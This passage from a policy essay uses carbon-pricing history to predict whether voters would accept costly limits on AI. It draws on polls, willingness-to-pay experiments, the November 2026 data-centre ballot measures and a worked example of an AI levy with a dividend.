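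Demand Progress got a much lower figure from a similar question. Fifty-four per cent wanted more government oversight even if it meant slower progress, 23 per cent wanted faster progress and 23 per cent were unsure. The wording probably explains much of the gap. Gallup asked about maintaining rules for "safety" and "data security", which few people oppose, while Demand Progress asked about more "government oversight", which many Americans dislike in any industry. But support can survive a direct counter-argument. In a 2025 Program for Public Consultation survey of 1,202 adults, people were receptive to the claim that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities of both parties still backed five proposals for regulating AI.

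Many of these respondents may not see slower development as a sacrifice. In the Gallup survey, only 30 per cent of those who preferred rules trusted AI to make fair decisions, compared with 56 per cent of those who preferred speed. Someone who distrusts AI and fears for their job could see a delay as a second benefit. The 80 per cent figure is therefore more comparable to the share of people who want climate action than to the share who would pay a carbon fee. AI was also a low priority for most voters. Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked it 29th of 39 issues in January, although its importance had risen more than any other issue's in a year.

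No published poll or experiment seems to vary what an AI limit would cost the respondent, the way AP-NORC varied its carbon fee. An equivalent for AI might ask whether people would support a right to a human decision-maker if it added $1, $10 or $75 to their monthly bills. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a suitable method, in which people choose between two regulatory proposals. The proposals vary in their purpose, who develops them and whether they are national or international, but not in price.

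A Harvard Business School survey comes closer because it mentioned what people would gain from automation. *Americans Support AI Taking 30% Of Jobs, According to New Study* (Allwork.Space, 2026) reports that respondents thought AI should take 30 per cent of jobs, and 58 per cent if it became faster, cheaper and more capable than people. They still objected to automating care and other work that depends on human connection. Much of the support for protecting jobs may therefore rest on doubts about how well AI performs, and those doubts will fade if AI keeps improving.

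Economists can also calculate what people ought to be willing to pay. American officials value a life at about 10 million dollars, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars a person. On that basis, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* suggests that spending 5 per cent of national output a year to reduce catastrophic AI risk could be justified. That is several hundred dollars a month per American. Most Americans would not agree to a climate fee of one dollar a month, so such a calculation is a poor guide to what they would vote for. It also concerns the risk of death, which is easier to price than a loss of influence.

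### When people have to choose

Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), based on a June survey of 3,152 adults, reports that use of AI rose significantly in a year even though trust in it stayed low.

Paying more for human work is the remedy that researchers have tested most directly. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by a human than for work generated by AI. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether people actually do, using a market for simple computer games with 1,025 participants. Some games were made by people directing an AI coding agent, and others by an AI system working alone. Buyers stated how much they would pay to play each game instead of a plainer version, under rules that made honesty the best strategy.

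Some buyers knew who had designed each game and others did not. If people value human work for its own sake, AI's advantage should shrink when they know:

preference for human work = (AI's price advantage when buyers don't know) − (AI's price advantage when they do)

AI-designed games sold for 6.8 cents more than human-designed ones when buyers didn't know who had designed them, and 6.0 cents more when they did. The preference for human designers was therefore worth 0.8 cents, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Buyers had noticed the labels, since they later recalled the designer correctly for 93 per cent of the games. Telling them that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either.

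The reported statistics are still compatible with a modest preference for human work, worth 6 or 7 cents, or nearly a fifth of the 37 cents that people in the first study would pay for a human-designed game. AI also helped make the "human" games, so nobody could buy one that a person had made alone. And a minute of play is very different from a novel, a funeral speech or a nurse's visit. Even so, the experiment is hard to reconcile with the idea that three-quarters of people would pay extra for human work in general.

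*Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split among parents of teenagers. It asked 993 American parents how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth 60 dollars, for their child's education. Parents whose figure exceeded a randomly drawn sum got the subscription, and the rest got that sum. About half had first read about a field experiment in which students who used AI for a semester scored nearly 20 per cent worse in quantitative reasoning when later tested without it.

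The warning changed parents' beliefs and policy preferences, but those who read it would pay about as much for the subscription as those who didn't. Fifty-seven per cent of those who read it would have preferred that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44 per cent of the others. Parents would, however, pay about 11 dollars more, a rise of over 60 per cent, if 80 per cent of teenagers in their state used AI than if 20 per cent did. Many explained that they didn't want their own child to fall behind.

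Bursztyn and colleagues call this a rat race. Each parent would rather that nobody used AI, but abstaining alone would only put their own child at a disadvantage. This is Olson's free-rider problem, and it suggests that personal restraint will do little against AI disempowerment, even among people who fear it. Someone who buys AI can therefore sincerely support a law against it. But the parents' two answers are not fully comparable, because they had money at stake only when they answered about the subscription, and nothing depended on what they said about a ban. Some of the support for a ban might disappear if parents had to pay for it.

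A law that removed AI services would take away something many people value. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. From how the share who would accept rose with the sum, they estimated that in March 2026 users would have needed $124.50 on average, though half would have accepted $11.40. Multiplying the average by 115 million users and 12 months puts the value to consumers at $172 billion a year.

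The average is so much higher than the median because a minority depends heavily on AI. Twelve per cent of users refused even 500 dollars. But 44 per cent of adults did not use these tools at all, so only about 28 per cent of adults would have lost more than 11.40 dollars' worth of AI in a month. That sum is less than a carbon price of 50 euros a tonne would add to the monthly petrol bill for a typical American car. Three-quarters of users had no paid subscription, so they would notice a tax on computing power mainly if their free service became worse or disappeared.

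The median loss has grown, though, from 52 cents in a small survey in December 2024 to 3.40 dollars in July 2025, so a limit that few people would have minded two years ago would now upset many more. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total value at 183 billion dollars by July 2026, but it attributes the latest growth to new users, and the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

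Nobody in these surveys had to give up AI, and people can exaggerate when refusing has no consequences. The question also asked each person to go without AI while everyone else kept it. If people value AI partly for keeping up with others, as the parents did, a limit on everyone would hurt each user less than these figures imply. But the figures could also be too low, because people may have forgotten about the AI built into search engines and customer service, and a month without AI is easier to plan around than a permanent ban.

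A field experiment on digital privacy shows how little it can take for people to act against a concern they have expressed. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, first reported in 2017, in which thousands of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology chose a digital wallet for some free bitcoin. The students said they cared about privacy, but the order in which the wallets appeared on the screen affected their choices, often against their stated preferences. More information about the privacy trade-offs did not bring their choices closer to those preferences. An offer of free pizza also made the students much more willing to hand over their friends' email addresses.

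The experiment suggests that people give up protection when keeping it takes even slight effort. That is a bigger problem for remedies that rely on individuals to refuse AI than for a rule that protects people unless they opt out. The experiment doesn't prove that the students' concern was insincere, because they had little to lose and many probably didn't stop to think.

### The data centre votes of November 2026

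On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI systems (CNBC, quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). All but one of the results went against data centres, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77 per cent of voters took that side.

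*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) describes twenty-one measures in Ohio, where some towns banned all data centres and others banned those using more than 25 megawatts. Several of the seven in Illinois were only advisory. A Wisconsin community decided to require voters' approval for any development costing more than 450 million dollars. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Mahoney therefore overstates the results by writing that voters everywhere else banned construction or halted all planned facilities.

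Electricity bills were a major complaint. An organiser in northern Florida told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centres at almost every door. *Voters elected governors to curb data centers* (Barrett, 2026) also describes power bills as an election issue, and *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds land use and local control. Politicians of both parties took up the issue. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said that residents should not pay "one dime more in utility costs" for some of the richest companies in history, according to Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* (2026). In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling the Republican incumbent "the face of data centers".

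The votes don't show that people will accept costly limits on AI, because the visible burden came from AI and not from a limit on it. Residents could blame their rising bills, the noise and the demand for water on a particular building and company. They voted for restrictions to avoid those burdens, much as people vote against a carbon tax to avoid paying more for petrol. The same dislike of traceable burdens that defeated carbon prices in Washington State and Switzerland worked in favour of limits on AI.

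Voters also kept their access to AI, because a chatbot works just as well from a data centre in another state. A town's ban may not even lower its electricity bills, since power grids serve whole regions. The 41 places were not a random sample of the country, because more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, which people start where opposition is already strong. But opposition extends beyond those places. A Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

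Some communities gave up money when they refused data centres. An official in Louisiana told Michigan Public that Meta's data centre in Richland Parish would earn construction workers $1.3 billion and raise almost $1 billion in taxes over five years. A town that refuses such a project may later have to raise taxes or do without a new school, but residents never receive a bill for the lost revenue.

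## What the carbon record predicts for costly AI remedies

Towns that rejected data centres in November 2026 will never see a charge for that decision. No government has yet asked voters to pay a visible price to keep people in charge of the economy or the state, so nobody knows how they would respond. Carbon pricing offers the closest long record of such requests, and it supports six predictions about AI remedies. All six are inferences from carbon policy, although one writer on AI politics makes a similar argument about price shocks.

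In the table, "high" confidence means several kinds of evidence agree, "moderate" means the evidence has a serious gap or exception, and "low" means the analogy is loose.

| Prediction | Carbon evidence behind it | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If a remedy has a visible cost, polls that leave out the cost will overstate its vote | Support fell before the votes in Washington State (2018) and Switzerland (2021) | High | Costly AI measures regularly do as well in votes as in cost-free polls |
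| A charge on users will meet more resistance than an equal charge on companies | About twice as many Americans supported a tax on power plants as a tax on electricity consumers | High | People support the same levy equally whether a survey says users or companies pay it |
| Payments that people don't notice won't protect a remedy | Australia's tax cuts and Canada's rebate | High | A government ends payments that few people knew about, and recipients force it to bring them back |
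| A large cost to an identifiable group will move its votes, unless the government compensates it | Milan's diesel ban, Dutch energy taxes and Germany's heating law | Moderate, but low for compensation | The group votes like similar people who escaped the cost, or compensation makes no difference |
| A price shock will reopen settled remedies | Canada after 2022 and Ireland in 2026 | Low | AI remedies survive a period of high inflation without any large party trying to suspend them |
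| A remedy that is in force and pays for known benefits will be harder to repeal than a similar one is to introduce | Washington's repeal vote (2024) and Stockholm's congestion charge | Moderate | Voters repeal such remedies as readily as they reject new ones |

### How much support could disappear

Support for regulating AI could fall a long way and still be near or above half. Millman (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, reports an October survey of 2,980 people in which 76 per cent thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the share who want more regulation at 66 per cent, up six points since December 2025. If a campaign reduced support by 20 points, as one is estimated to have done in Washington State in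 2018, the first figure would fall to 56 per cent and the second to 46. Support for a specific measure would probably start lower, because people who want more regulation in general disagree about what it should be.

Support for restricting data centres didn't shrink in this way. In the survey Millman reports, 78 per cent wanted more regulation of them, and soon afterwards 77 per cent of voters in the 41 local contests sided against data centres. Those places weren't typical and the questions differed, but the prediction implies that support will fall little or not at all when a restriction costs voters nothing they can see.

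Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, describes a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were nevertheless split on whether it was acceptable to slow AI development and perhaps fall behind other countries, even though the poll mentioned no cost to their own households.

CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) found stronger support. The group, which develops policies for sharing the gains from AI, tested 79 economic policies on 56,000 people. Respondents read a short argument for and against each policy and then had to choose a side. Majorities supported 61 of the policies, and at least 70% of respondents supported each of the top dozen. But a one-sentence objection is much weaker than months of advertising. The popular policies also tended to take money from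 companies and the rich, so the survey is weak evidence of what people would pay themselves.

It does support the prediction about who pays. So does a survey reported in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026), in which 69 per cent favoured making AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund. Distrust probably explains part of this. According to Millman, 71 per cent of Americans don't trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest over data centres. But 59 per cent have no trust in the national government on the same issue, and the government would collect any levy. Voters can also reject a charge that most of them would never pay, as Swiss voters did with the inheritance tax.

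### An AI levy with a dividend

Suppose a government puts a 20 per cent levy on spending on AI services and shares the revenue equally. The figures below are invented and assume that there are only three users, that AI companies pass on the whole levy and that nobody changes how much they buy.

| User | Yearly spending on AI | Levy | Dividend | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | $120 | $24 | $184 | +$160 |
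| Regular | $240 | $48 | $184 | +$136 |
| Heavy | $2,400 | $480 | $184 | −$296 |

Two of the three users gain, as in the earlier carbon tax example, but their gains are far larger relative to what they pay. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, the regular user's levy feels like 96 dollars, still much less than the dividend, so loss aversion alone should not defeat this levy. Under the same assumption, the middle household in the carbon example felt worse off.

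Mistaken beliefs could defeat it if the mistakes are large enough. Canadians underestimated their carbon rebates by 32 per cent on average in Ontario and 40 per cent in Saskatchewan. If the regular user made an error of that size, they would still expect a dividend of at least 110 dollars and a net gain of at least 62. French respondents were much more pessimistic, with an average error roughly as large as the dividend itself. If the three AI users also ignored the whole dividend, they would expect to lose 24, 48 and 480 dollars, and all would have reason to vote no.

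People could oppose a costly AI remedy without being selfish or objecting to how it shares its costs. Douenne and Fabre present pessimism about a policy's effects as a third, separate explanation for opposition. This pessimism is hard to correct. In France, only 30 per cent of those who expected a loss gave up that belief when told they would probably gain, and giving it up raised outright approval by roughly 35 points on average. If both figures held for AI, correcting people who wrongly expected to lose would raise approval among them by only about 10 points.

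AI users might misjudge their costs less than the French did, because 20 per cent of a subscription is easier to work out than the carbon cost of petrol, heating and everything that travels by lorry. Most people would not pay the levy directly, since only about one American adult in seven had a paid AI subscription in March 2026. But businesses would also pay it and pass some of the cost on in the price of other goods, and opponents could then claim almost any figure for that hidden cost.

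The heavy user, perhaps a freelance programmer, has a reason to fight the levy and can avoid it more easily than a commuter can avoid a fuel tax. If the heavy user halved their spending, the levy would raise 312 dollars instead of 552, and each dividend would drop to 104 dollars. The light user would then gain 80 dollars, half of what the government had promised, and the regular user would gain 56 dollars, less than half of what they were promised. The dividend also gives everyone who receives it a reason to want AI spending to grow, which conflicts with the levy's purpose if it is meant to protect human work.

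### What to expect for each remedy

| Remedy | Likely reception | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Slower development | Majority support that shrinks once opponents talk about rival countries | Moderate |
| Tax on computing power or AI revenue | Popular while companies seem to pay, much less so if subscriptions visibly rise | Moderate |
| Limits on replacing workers | Popular at first, with resistance from employers and from customers who notice higher prices | Low |
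| Required human decision-makers | Easy to adopt, then vulnerable if waits or fees grow | Low |
| Forgoing AI or paying more for human work | Wide approval and little action | High |

**Slower development** would burden households least, but people haven't had to choose between it and other things they want. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 per cent of Americans hold that view. Yet similar shares of Democrats and Republicans want the government to prioritise innovation as well as human control and the protection of workers. An international agreement would address the objection that other countries will race ahead. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the experiment on regulatory proposals, compared support for national and international rules among 14,239 people in seven countries. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred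 international rules. The idea was least popular in the two countries whose agreement would matter most, with Americans showing no clear preference and the Chinese preferring national rules.

**A tax on AI** could take several forms, and the carbon record suggests that those that don't appear on users' bills would meet less backlash. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* suggests that governments could tax tokens, the small units of text that AI systems process, or change capital gains tax, and invest some of the revenue in a permanent public fund. Leicht, in *Seductive Salience*, argues that higher corporate income taxes would be just as effective politically as a token tax and much better policy. They should also be easier to defend, because a token tax can appear on customers' invoices.

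The fund would need to pay for things that people notice. Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund, a proposal described in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), would use contributions from technology firms to support workers, infrastructure and environmental repair. If it paid for local training courses, repealing it would take away something people already had, just as repealing Washington's climate law would have ended free bus travel. Resources reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have called for a permanent fund. The industry therefore might not lead a campaign against one, though companies that like the idea may still fight the tax rate.

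The costs of **limits on replacing workers** and **requirements for human decision-makers** are hidden in prices and waiting times, much as the cost of fuel-efficiency standards is hidden in the price of a car. That limits backlash only until people can picture the cost, as Germans did with heat pumps. A patient who waits six weeks for a human doctor, and knows an AI system could have answered in a minute, would notice the delay and know which law to blame. People may also be less supportive of government rules at work than elsewhere. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, respondents preferred government to private authority over AI in policing and warfare but had no clear preference in the workplace.

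**Forgoing AI** has the most confident forecast because it relies least on the carbon analogy. Parents who wanted AI banned from education and buyers who liked the idea of human-made games have already shown that such views change little about what people pay for.

### AI's own visible costs

The predictions assume that the remedy is what costs people money. That fairly described carbon pricing, because a driver who voted against it kept cheaper petrol and noticed no immediate harm. But voters who reject an AI remedy may continue to suffer visible losses from AI. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* lists people who already suffer such losses and usually don't share the profits, including residents near data centres with higher electricity bills, workers replaced by AI systems and writers whose work companies used to train models.

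Anger over jobs lost to AI could help a remedy, just as anger about fuel prices hurt carbon taxes. If people who lose a large sum to a green policy change their votes, people who lose a job to AI probably will too. Resources predicts that voters will reward anti-AI candidates if job losses approach those of the Great Depression. It also cites an estimate that local opposition has halted or delayed about $156 billion of data centre investment.

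But the remedy for a high electricity bill is a different tariff, which would do nothing for people's influence over government. Resources advises developers to hire locally and avoid large tax breaks, just as wind and solar companies have learned to offer benefits to host communities. A town that accepts such terms has settled its complaint, but companies can still replace workers elsewhere as quickly as before.

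### Giving up a service and paying more for fuel

Drivers can't easily replace petrol, whereas most people managed without AI tools a few years ago. A small charge on AI should therefore provoke less anger than a fuel tax that costs the same. It is also less likely to become a target whenever prices rise, because an oil shock raises the price of fuel, which includes the carbon tax, rather than the price of AI. This difference is the main reason for low confidence in the prediction about price shocks. Leicht makes a broader case for that prediction, arguing that once AI becomes a leading political issue, policy will depend more on inflation and the general economic mood than on the merits of any measure. Navigator Research found that people want politicians to give AI more priority but still rank it behind inflation and the economy.

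Writers disagree about whether addressing AI risk or climate change requires the larger sacrifice. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* argues that AI safety will cost very little compared with the trillions needed to rebuild the energy system. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by a climate campaigner, argues that it is much harder to persuade people to accept restraint on AI because its benefits are so large, and notes that nobody promised fossil fuels would cure cancer. But fossil fuels did bring warm homes and cheap travel, so the contrast is weaker than the campaigner suggests.

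The two may concern different costs. Testing a model before release is cheap compared with replacing every boiler in a country, but keeping people in jobs that AI could do better means giving up part of what AI could produce, and that loss grows as AI improves. Cutting carbon instead became cheaper over time, because the price of solar panels and batteries fell while governments argued about taxes. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* expresses doubt that safe AI will ever be the cheaper option, as clean energy often is. A remedy for disempowerment may therefore be easiest to pass early, when people have the least to give up, though the need for it will also be least apparent then.

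### Sooner and closer benefits

The 2035 Initiative's *Rebate schemes haven't fixed the politics of carbon pricing* says carbon taxes struggle partly because people pay now for a safe climate in the distant future. Some AI remedies would bring benefits sooner. Someone with a right to speak to a human official would benefit the first time a computer wrongly stopped their payments. That benefit is more like the shorter queues from Stockholm's congestion charge than like avoided CO2, and it could win over people who had opposed the rule.

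Preserving human influence over politics is much less tangible. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* points out that success in AI safety often means nothing happened, which gives supporters little to celebrate. Campaigners might do better to talk about jobs. *Notes from the other existential risk* cites an Anthropic survey in which 64 per cent of respondents worried about job loss and 27 per cent about AI systems acting against human wishes, the lowest share for any concern.

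### Will AI stay less partisan than climate change?

In March 2026, 87 per cent of Democrats and 31 per cent of Republicans thought the government was doing too little about climate change, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026). On regulating AI, Millman reports figures of 86 and 68 per cent, a gap of 18 points instead of 56. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* also found that neither left-right ideology nor trust in government predicted support for regulating AI. If that lasted, an AI remedy would avoid the political division that explained most of the difference between Washington's precincts.

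There are good reasons to doubt that it will last. Respondents to these questions weren't asked to pay for anything, and ideology may matter more once a measure has a price and a sponsor. Labow found that 39 per cent of Americans trust neither party to handle AI well and that the rest are almost evenly divided, so either party could still claim the issue. Beliefs about AI's economic effects already tend to follow political lines in North America, and politicians could easily exploit them, according to research described by Dolan (2026) in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*. Australia's main parties agreed on emissions trading for only about two years.

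Campaigners have drawn opposite lessons from climate politics. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes activists who want to copy the climate movement by building broad public support. *Notes from the other existential risk* agrees that AI lacks such a movement and warns that a crisis alone won't bring reform. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* uses climate change as a warning about polarisation and urges campaigners not to take sides on unrelated issues. Leicht would keep measures that need careful design away from public attention for as long as possible, but accepts that large-scale redistribution can't pass without that attention.

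Some of the carbon record supports Leicht. Switzerland's heating levy and Washington's climate law both began in legislatures and survived later public votes, though voters might have rejected them if asked at the start. Canada's fuel charge also began in a legislature, but it ended after only six years, after the opposition had made it a national issue. Leicht admits to being troubled by the idea of delaying the public's say. This is a bigger problem for remedies to disempowerment, because a government that avoided asking voters would weaken the public influence it meant to protect.
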